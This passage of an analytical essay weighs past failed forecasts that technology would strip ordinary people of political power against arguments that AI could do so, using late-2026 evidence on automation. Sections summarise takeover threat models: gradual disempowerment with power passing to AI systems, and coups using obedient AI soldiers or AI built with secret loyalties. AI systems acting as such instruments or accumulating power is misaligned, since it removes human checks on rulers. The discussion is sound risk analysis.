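| Totalitarian control | Right about weapons, less so about communications | Wrong | Wrong |
| Cybernation | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Post-industrial society | Right | Wrong | Right about bargaining power, wrong about the vote |
| Drones | Right | Right about starting wars, wrong about winning them | Partly right so far |

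The cybernation row covers Michael and the Triple Revolution memorandum. Willhelm's narrower forecast about Black Americans did better.

Seven of the eight forecasts count as partial hits, because a forecast needs only one correct part to qualify. Four of the seven were right only about the technology. The other three, about colonial firepower, post-industrial society and drones, were also partly right about how much rulers would need ordinary people or how much power those people would keep.

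### Technological and political causes

Four causes of failure were mainly technological. First, the machines needed more people than the forecasters expected. Tanks and bombers needed mechanics and factories, Maxim guns needed African soldiers to fire them and hold the territory they won, and drones in Ukraine still need infantry. Second, cheap weapons spread alongside the expensive ones, which weakened colonial rule and undermined Orwell's forecast about the bomb. Third, governing a place took more than the ability to destroy it, as the RAF found in Iraq and the United States in Afghanistan, and an atomic bomb was no use against a strike. Fourth, most workers who lost jobs to machines found other work, so Scott, the cybernation writers, Gorz and Rifkin underestimated how much would be left.

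The other three causes were political. Rival governments built the same machines, so numbers mattered again, as they did for tanks after 1940 and for drones in Ukraine. Enforcers could also refuse orders, and their refusal brought down the communist governments of eastern Europe and, in Portugal, a dictatorship fighting to keep its colonies. Finally, people kept their rights after the need that had helped them win those rights faded. Citizens still had the vote after governments stopped drafting them, as did workers after their strikes grew weaker.

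These seven causes only partly explain why experts never took power. Experts also seldom acted together, and an employer could usually replace any one of them.

If a forecast missed because the machines had a weakness, that explanation holds only until someone builds one without it. Political causes can outlast such improvements, but each depends on conditions that could change. Rivalry between states protects people only while other states are strong enough to compete, and the vote protects them only while governments that lose elections leave office. Soldiers' refusal to fire also depends on technology because, as Arendt saw, it is possible only while weapons need soldiers to fire them.

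Most of the forecasts failed for several reasons at once, so removing one obstacle would not have made them come true. For example, the atomic bomb would have been useless for policing a city even if rebels had never obtained cheap rifles. This makes the record stronger evidence than a simple count of misses. But none of the eight machines removed most of the obstacles together, so the record doesn't show what would happen if one did.

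### From eight misses to the next forecast

Some people treat the record of failed forecasts as an argument against new ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, complain that people who expect technology to cause mass unemployment give no clear reason why this time should be different. How much can eight failed forecasts prove?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of problem in the eighteenth century. After $s$ hits in $n$ trials, the chance that the next trial is a hit is

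$$P = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule treats every hit rate from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely before any forecasts are counted. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record.

With no hits in eight forecasts, the chance for the next one is 1 in 10. If the three that were right about more than the machine count as half a hit each, $s$ is 1.5 and the chance rises to 1 in 4. (Laplace did not design the rule for half hits, so this is an improvisation.)

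The eight forecasts were also not independent. Orwell took his picture of the world from Burnham, and the automation writers shared most of their assumptions. One could sort the forecasts into three families: weapons that replace soldiers, machines that replace workers, and small groups that control everyone else. If each family counts as a single trial without a hit, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 5 chance of a hit on the next trial.

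None of these numbers is very reliable. They differ by a factor of two and a half even though they come from the same history. With only eight real trials, the choice of imaginary ones also affects the result a good deal. Some statisticians would add half a hit and half a miss instead of one of each, which would lower the first estimate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 18.

Eight trials also leave a wide range of possibilities open. If three in ten such forecasts were going to come true, eight in a row would still miss about 6 per cent of the time. And a low chance for one forecast is less reassuring over many. Under Laplace's rule each further miss makes the next hit a little less likely, so the chance that another eight all miss is

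$$\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{10}{11} \times \cdots \times \frac{16}{17} = \frac{9}{17}$$

That leaves a 47 per cent chance that at least one forecast is correct. One might be enough if people who lost their power could not get it back.

The most serious problem is that the rule treats forecasts like tosses of the same coin. Someone who thinks the next machine differs from the tank and the atomic bomb rejects that assumption, so counting the earlier misses again does not answer their argument.

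### Which forecasts people remember

The eight forecasts are all famous, several of them for being wrong, so they are not a random sample. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments on that question were anecdotal. Believers in long-range forecasting listed predictions that looked prescient, and skeptics listed embarrassing failures. A list of failed forecasts about political power has the same weakness.

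When people lose leverage slowly, there is often no famous prediction of it. The number of large American strikes has fallen by more than 90 percent since the 1970s, and governments with enough oil already do without taxing most of their people. Hardly anyone describes either as a forecast that came true. A record that starts in the 1880s also leaves out earlier cases. If Andreski was right that expensive weapons tended to produce small ruling groups of warriors, then military technology kept most people weak for long periods before anyone wrote forecasts about it.

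The bias could also run the other way. Nobody has counted the forgotten pamphlets and speeches that made similar predictions and were wrong.

Some forecasts may have failed because people took them seriously. French politicians rejected de Gaulle's professional corps partly because they feared it would threaten the Republic, so nobody found out whether it would have. Reuther, the union leader whom Wiener had warned about automation, later helped recommend public jobs for people who could not find other work.

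It is much easier to suggest than to show that a warning prevented what it predicted. The Triple Revolution memorandum, for instance, came too late to have prompted the tax cut that helped bring unemployment down. But where a warning did lead to reform, the missed forecast is no reason to ignore the next warning, because it would show that people could prevent the outcome and did so because they were warned.

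### How accurate long-range forecasts are

The forecasters did much better on machines than on politics. Research on long-range forecasting suggests that this is not peculiar to them.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, from varied sources including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors averaged 0.95, while those about weapons fired at visible targets averaged 0.50.

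Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if a working system existed anywhere in the world, even if no army had used it in battle. They chose this standard to separate technology from politics, so their result bears only on the technical premise. The result is also generous to the forecasters, because Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, removed the forecasters' caveats, and did not count important technologies that the forecasters failed to foresee.

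Other studies give lower figures. Kott and Perconti cite one by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 per cent of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, though its test was stricter because the event had to happen close to the predicted date. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* covers 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct.

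*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers forecasts about technology and other subjects, taken from 16 reports and looking ten or more years ahead. Mullins could check 435 of them, of which 152, or 35 per cent, came true at about the right time.

| Subject | Forecasts checked | Came true on time |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 56 (41%) |
| Technology | 128 | 47 (37%) |
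| Economy | 91 | 17 (19%) |

Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were about as accurate as those for ten, and when the timing was wrong, events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later. A forecast that hasn't come true may therefore still do so, as the forecasts of smaller armies eventually did.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned this study, had difficulty learning much from it. Many old forecasts are vague, few forecasters stated how confident they were, and there is seldom a simple forecasting method to compare the results with. A forecaster can also get a high score just by choosing easy questions.

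*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoided some of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. Specialists in nuclear weapons predicted new nuclear powers better than the other forecasters did, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage in predicting border changes. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

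On average, the forecasters overestimated how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They may have misjudged the danger, or governments that shared their fears may have worked harder to prevent the spread of these weapons. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone, and the same problem affects forecasts that technology would make ordinary people politically dispensable.

None of these studies tested a claim as broad as "ordinary people will lose power". Such a forecast is also difficult because all three of its parts have to come true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the technical premise has a 76 per cent chance, as in Kott and Perconti's study, and that each later step has a 35 per cent chance if the one before it holds. The chance of a full hit is then

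$$0.76 \times 0.35 \times 0.35 \approx 0.09$$

If eight independent forecasts each had that chance of coming true, the chance that all eight would miss is nearly half. The record is therefore about what the ordinary difficulty of forecasting would produce, and explaining it does not require a law that keeps rulers dependent on their people.

### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief gave the best-known example of a long trend that broke. In a passage reprinted on the website Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that machines would reduce the role of workers just as tractors had reduced and then eliminated the role of horses on farms.

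Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph spread. Laplace's rule, applied to those six decades of growth, would have given a 1 in 8 chance of a fall in the next decade. Numbers kept rising into the 1910s, so the rule would have looked sound until shortly before the population collapsed.

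The online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why earlier predictions of the horse's decline failed. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, so some people expected canals to reduce the need for horses, but cheaper transport led people to send far more goods. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Growing demand and new tasks kept horses in work, much as they later kept people in work despite cybernation.

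Then the internal combustion engine replaced horses in nearly all their tasks, though even this took decades. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960 the country's horse population was 85 per cent below its peak.

Economists often answer such warnings with the principle of comparative advantage, under which a worker who is worse than a machine at everything is still relatively better at something. The essay uses an example to show why this did not keep horses in work. A horse can plough one acre a day or do 5 ton-miles of hauling, while a tractor can plough five acres or do 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time for another 10 ton-miles. The farmer will keep the horse only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than the horse costs to keep. Although the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, most horses still became too expensive.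 A person in the same position would still have a comparative advantage but would earn too little to live on.

The main reply to Leontief, from Acemoglu and Restrepo, is that people are better than machines at new and more complex tasks, while horses were not. The railways gave horses new work, but it was still pulling things, whereas a clerk's daughter could become a programmer. In American data since 1980, employment grew about 5 per cent faster over ten years in occupations where the share of jobs with new titles was 10 percentage points higher at the start of the decade. Acemoglu and Restrepo link about half of the growth in employment from 1980 to 2007 to this pattern. This is a correlation, and employers may invent new titles in occupations they already expect to expand.

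They also explain why automation might correct itself. When machines push wages down, employing people becomes cheaper, so inventors have more reason to create new tasks for them and less reason to automate. But this works only if inventing such tasks does not become permanently harder than automating old ones. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018) presents a later version of the model. In that version, the economy eventually automates every task if capital stays cheap enough relative to wages, so Leontief's outcome is possible even in his critics' model.

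Leontief's timing was poor. In 1982, with unemployment at about 10 per cent, he worried that it was rising from one business cycle to the next. Conversable Economist (2016), an economics blog, notes that unemployment later fell to 5.5 per cent or below several times, and that the harm was instead disruption for displaced workers and greater wage inequality. His record on other subjects was not strong either. Mullins could check 16 forecasts from a 1970s report on the world economy by Leontief and his colleagues, and four had come true on time.

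Leontief had already acknowledged the weakness in his comparison of workers to horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), he wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted voters to choose a shorter working week, with government support for family incomes. The American manufacturing week had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which spread the remaining work among more people, but it had hardly changed since.

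This reply matters more for political power than the argument about new tasks. Farmers needed horses for centuries, but horses could never organise and refuse to work, so they had no power to lose when tractors replaced them. Leontief expected people, who do have such power, to use it to get a share of what the machines produced. He took for granted that they would still have the vote when employers no longer needed their work.

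## The argument that AI differs from earlier machines

Leontief counted on voters to share out what the machines produced, but since 2016 several writers have argued that AI could deprive people of political power as well as work. Most of them accept that earlier machines did not do this, so they have to explain why AI would be different.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that earlier machines still left work for people to do. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody had to decide what to calculate. They point out that pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, despite the automation in that time.

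General-purpose AI could make the decisions too. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reply to Leontief, that displaced workers move on to new tasks, fails if AI can learn a new task as fast as a person can. AI could also generate the income that governments tax, do the work of officials, monitor the population and control armed drones. Earlier machines mostly removed one reason at a time for governments to depend on ordinary people. When governments stopped drafting young men, for example, they still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

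If AI closed all the channels at once, people would have nothing left to withhold and so no bargaining power. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* adds that this could happen without mass unemployment. The economist Alex Imas expects people to move into "relational" jobs, in which customers pay partly for human contact. The essay replies that little happens if personal chefs and fitness instructors go on strike. That is true of chefs, but Imas's list also includes nurses and childcare workers, whose strikes cause trouble within hours.

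### Who would gain power

The political scientists Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk made an early version of the argument in 2016, in The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise*. They took from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that elites accept democracy when it costs them less than repression would. Let $D$ be what the rich expect to lose to redistribution under democracy, $R$ the cost of the police and soldiers they would need to rule without it, and $U$ the damage that strikes and unrest would do to their businesses. The rich then put up with democracy as long as

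$$D < R + U$$

Drutman and Mounk expect automation to raise $D$, because a larger and poorer majority will vote for more redistribution. They expect $R$ to fall, because drones and surveillance software will replace most guards, and the rich can pay the rest enough to keep them loyal. They also expect $U$ to fall, because robots keep working through a general strike. Mounk made the same case two years later in MPR News' *Intelligence Squared debate* (2018).

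The rise in $D$ is the least certain of the three changes. Suppose a modest income for everyone costs 20 per cent of a country's output. If AI made output ten times as large, the same income would cost 2 per cent, and the rich might be willing to pay that to keep the peace. But voters might ask for more, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI businesses could bid up the price of land and energy, which people also need.

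Drutman and Mounk blame a self-interested elite, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that lets AI decide, and a government that relies on human soldiers and officials falls behind its rivals. Power may end up with the AI systems instead of with any person. Wages might not provide a warning, because in a graph in the paper, inspired by economists' simulations, they rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

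Kulveit and colleagues also believe that governments serve people mostly because they depend on them, and that elections matter less than they seem to. They don't measure this, and they admit that nobody has seen what happens when a government no longer depends on its people.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine concentrate on incentives in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which includes a revised version of Laine's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. They argue that governments build schools and courts largely because productive people pay more tax, and that companies pay well because they need skilled staff. Parents may always prefer human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. (It would still have a reason if the parents could vote it out.)

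*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. Plotters have always needed many people to cooperate or at least stand aside, which is why the Moscow coup of 1991 failed. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems trained to obey him would not need that cooperation. The paper also warns that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that a government later adopts, or that one small group could have sole use of the most capable systems. Such a coup could happen while most people still had jobs, because AI would have to replace only those who might refuse the order. Renan's imaginary scholars also needed forces that would not refuse, and planned to use an obedient troop in some corner of Asia.

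Von Knebel ranks the automation of work, and the inequality it could bring, as a greater danger to democracy than the automation of armies and cheaper repression. But he set revolutions aside and looked mainly at cases in which rulers introduced democracy themselves, so soldiers' refusals to obey were bound to count for less. Such refusals decided the outcome in Petrograd, Bucharest and Lisbon, while workers in rich countries kept the vote after their strikes had weakened. This history suggests that automated soldiers and police would be the greater danger.

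The writers also disagree about what to do. Drutman and Mounk want governments to redistribute wealth while there is still a middle class. Kulveit and colleagues think this would only shift the problem, because people would rely on payments from a government that no longer needed them. Drago and Laine want strong democratic institutions and an economy in which people are still useful. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and they want more than one group to have access to the best systems.

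Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes the argument seriously but treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome. He thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine, and von Knebel all compare a country that gets its income from AI with a rentier state, which depends little on taxing its people because it has other income, such as oil revenue. If rentier states neglect or silence their citizens, that is some real-world evidence for the argument.

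Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the political part of this claim on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of the economy, and found that it went with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports, which employ many more people, did not. He found at least some support for three explanations:

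- governments with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less say;
- they can afford larger security forces;
- oil wealth does not bring the social changes, such as more schooling and specialised work, that usually come with growth.

The link between taxes and representation comes mainly from the history of England and France. Ross cites John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

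In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole finding. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they compared each country with itself over time, so that they would not mistake lasting differences in religion or colonial history for an effect of oil. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many versions of the analysis they became more democratic. Andersen and Ross replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil profits that foreign companies had previously kept, and that a test averaging over two centuries would not detect this. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross still thought there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

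The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is weaker. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that sudden gains in resource income had no effect on the political system in democracies, though they made some autocracies harsher. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known case, had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13.5 per cent of its economy, a larger share than Ecuador's or Indonesia's, yet it has remained one of the world's most democratic countries.

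In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Dunning argues that a government with oil can pay for schools and pensions without taxing the rich, who therefore fear democracy less. This explanation would not carry over easily to AI, because the rich would own the AI and the government would have to tax them to share the profits from it.

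Many oil states also treat their people better than the word "curse" suggests. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman alongside Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about as much oil and gas income per person, but its infant mortality was 109 per thousand in 2010.

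Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Oman's sultan, who fought an armed rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s, spent heavily on public services. In 2011, when protests were bringing down Arab governments, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. These rulers did not need their people's taxes but had to prevent a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would keep protecting people, because a government with advanced AI could detect nearly every threat and armed drones might make an uprising hopeless. Von Knebel thinks that autocrats who kept paying for services anyway might have the most stable governments, with subjects who were comfortable but had no power.

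Oil and AI also produce money in different ways:

| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly foreign buyers | Buyers at home and abroad |
| Who receives the money first | Usually the government | Companies, which the government has to tax |
| People needed to produce it | Few | Few |
| Does it run out? | Yes | No |
| Could it replace soldiers and officials? | No | Possibly |

If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, a government would become independent of its taxpayers only by capturing the profits of AI companies. If it failed to do so, it might have to please those companies instead.

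A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, but Norwegians still do the country's work, pay most of its other taxes and serve in its army. Oil states can therefore show what happens when a government needs its people less as taxpayers, but not what happens when it hardly needs them at all.

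### Votes and laws

People do not have to be economically useful to vote. Pensioners keep the right, and so do people who lose work to machines. A constitution also stays in force when the economy changes. Even *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* lists this kind of institutional inertia first among the reasons its own forecast might fail. Brookings' *Automation presents a political challenge but also an opportunity* cites a study in which American areas that had gained more robots between 1993 and 2007 were more likely to choose Trump in 2016. Voters could also use the power they have now to secure a share of AI's profits before their work loses its value.

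The reply is that a law protects no one unless people enforce it. Pensioners live among workers, soldiers and police officers who expect to become pensioners and do not want chaos. If AI systems did all their jobs, a government that ignored an election might meet no resistance. Kulveit and colleagues add that elections could continue but matter less, as politicians came to rely on AI to write and interpret laws.

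This objection repeats one of the reasons earlier forecasts failed, which is that rights survived even after governments came to need people less. But those governments still needed people in other ways, so the evidence does not show what would happen if governments did not need them at all, which is the situation these writers fear.

### Slow organisations

Even very capable AI changes nothing until organisations use it, which may take decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), compares AI with electricity and the internet. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until owners redesigned their buildings and work to suit the motors. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine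 how quickly it has effects. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. A police force or an army has to change its training, laws and chain of command before it can hand work to a machine, which gives voters, courts and unions time to respond.

One reply is that competition punishes delay, since a company or an army that adapts slowly may lose to one that does not. Another comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), who expect in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will compress a century of technical progress into less than ten years. They agree that institutions are slow, but those institutions include parliaments and courts. If technology moves ten times as fast and elections still come every four years, voters get a tenth as many chances to respond to each change. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that institutions need serious reform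 to keep serving their purpose.

This objection is largely new, because none of the eight earlier forecasts failed mainly through slow adoption. Slow adoption could also make Drutman and Mounk miss their thirty-year deadline of 2046 but still be right about what comes later, just as armies did shrink, but later than forecasters had predicted.

### Rivals within the elite

Members of the elite often need the public's help against each other. In 1867 the British Conservative Benjamin Disraeli accepted a reform that roughly doubled the electorate in England and Wales, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. De Gaulle appealed to conscripts against his own generals in 1961, and Yeltsin appealed to Muscovites against the coup plotters in 1991. As long as AI companies, generals, parties and rich families want different things, one of them should find it worthwhile to offer the public something in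 return for support.

But politicians court people who have something to give. De Gaulle and Yeltsin succeeded largely because soldiers listened to their appeals, which automated weapons would not have done. Rivals might seek allies with more computing power instead of popular support. The political scientist Adam Przeworski has argued that losing parties accept elections partly because the vote count gives them some idea of how a fight would go. If machines decided fights, the vote count would be a much weaker guide to the outcome.

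The rivalry that protected ordinary people in the past was mainly between states. Rivalry within a country is a somewhat different protection, and a more promising one if elections still decide who governs. Rival groups then have reason to compete for even a small advantage in votes, even if the voters' labour is no longer useful. This protection disappears if one group gets far ahead of the others, which is why Davidson and his co-authors worry so much about exclusive access. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise want data centres spread across democratic countries and the best AI available to many groups.

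### AI in the hands of citizens

Citizens could use AI too. It could help a union plan a strike, a small newspaper search a government's accounts, or voters understand how a complicated bill would affect them. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building tools now for bargaining and making collective decisions. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Von Knebel cites a prediction that autonomous weapons will reach groups outside government within two decades, which would give rulers a reason to keep the public content. He notes that the weapons would also reach people nobody wants to have them.

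The weapons part of this objection repeats Orwell's exception, with cheap drones in place of cheap rifles. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* replies that a government could set a highly capable AI analyst to watch every citizen and break up a movement before it had any drones. A citizen with a good AI model would also face a government with the same model and far more computers to run it on.

The idea that AI could help people act together is newer, and its best available precedent is the internet. Many people once expected the internet to favour protesters, but Chenoweth blames online organising for part of their recent failures. AI might do better if it helped with the slow work of organising, such as keeping members informed, settling disputes and raising money. A movement would still need members who could do some harm by refusing to cooperate.

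## How far AI has replaced workers, soldiers and police by late 2026

By late 2026 AI had taken over some office work and some military targeting, but people could still seriously harm governments by refusing to work, fight or make arrests. The evidence is better on work than on fighting or policing, because employers publish more figures than armies and secret police do.

### Office work

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, according to a study described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The study is by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

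Firms never hired most of the 1.5 million missing workers, a pattern Donald Michael predicted in 1962. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing also casts doubt on AI's role, because white-collar employment began to fall five months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have replaced many people with it.

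Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen avoided some of these problems by using American payroll records to compare workers within the same firms. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers' employment held steady. High interest rates are a less likely explanation for this difference because they should affect a whole firm. But in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that firms adopting AI had mostly rearranged tasks rather than cut staff.

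Companies that use a lot of AI are adding staff faster than those least exposed to AI, according to research by the accounting firm PwC that Fortune (2026) describes. Growing companies may have more money to spend on AI, so this does not show that AI creates jobs. The new staff also seem to be more senior.

Displaced workers mostly found other work after earlier waves of automation, and so far they still seem to. In *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, Guastella (2026) discusses a Burning Glass analysis suggesting that Americans without degrees may have their best job market in years. Part of the evidence is that the gap between their unemployment rate and that of graduates has narrowed, but this could also happen because graduates are doing worse.

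The consultancy McKinsey expects new American jobs to outnumber automated ones over the next decade, with much of the growth in health care, construction and management. But its report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million people may have to leave shrinking occupations, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. If McKinsey is right about health care, more people will work in an industry where strikes are already common.

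### Research on AI itself

AI companies use their own systems more heavily than almost anyone else, so their research departments give an early view of how far AI can replace skilled staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, finished research work without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
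|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the agents may have improved by less than the table suggests.

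Even a success rate of 46 per cent leaves people with a lot to do, because most projects consist of many tasks. If a project needs five tasks of two to four hours, and success on one does not affect the others, the chance that agents finish all five unaided is

$$0.46^5 \approx 0.02$$

At March's rate of 23 per cent, the chance was 32 times smaller. If success rates keep rising, agents could therefore go quite suddenly from rarely finishing a whole project to usually finishing one.

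The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. In a later METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

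Google DeepMind was more cautious in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating parts of it. The news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

The next month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI speeds up many tasks while people's decisions still set the overall pace. OpenAI wrote in September that people there still choose the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a model.

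Unlike Veblen's engineers, AI researchers have acted together to use their leverage. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

The same threat might be less effective now. In OpenAI's 2026 survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and the company would still need the other 60 per cent of the team.

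### Physical work

Robots have advanced much less than software. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, or roughly one for every hundred manufacturing workers in the world. Most repeat a fixed set of movements in places that engineers have arranged for them. Amazon had about a million warehouse robots by mid-2025 but still employed more than 1.5 million people.

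The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Shipments are growing quickly, but even a hundred times as many robots would equal less than 1 per cent of the American workforce. Construction workers, nurses and lorry drivers could therefore still cause serious disruption by striking in 2026, as could most of the miners, electricians and dockers on whom AI companies depend.

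### Choosing targets

The American military's Maven system, which Palantir supplies, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and suggests targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied an army corps's use of it in exercises. She reported that a targeting unit of about 20 people could match the output of one that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the clearest evidence that AI can replace military staff, although an exercise is easier than a war and the comparison leaves out the people who collect the intelligence or carry out the strikes.

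Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten people had shared the approvals and worked without a break, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand, so the real time per target may have been longer.

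One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's Claude model reportedly ran inside Maven. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision.

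That person can still refuse, but a unit of 20 has far fewer people who might object than one of 2,000. A tired officer who sees only a recommendation on a screen may also have little reason to doubt it.

People still did most of the fighting, and militaries still need large numbers of them for work other than targeting. Pilots flew the aircraft that carried out many of the strikes, and a single American aircraft carrier sails with about 5,000 people. Ukraine is still short of infantry despite its drones.

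The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. A memo of 30 November, obtained by the news site DefenseScoop, sets a goal of starting operations by 1 October 2027. The new command is not yet evidence that the army can shrink, because armies grew after air forces were created inside or beside them.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, states at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, a newsletter, experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The rules would cover war rather than policing, so a government could still be free to use an armed robot against a crowd in its own country.

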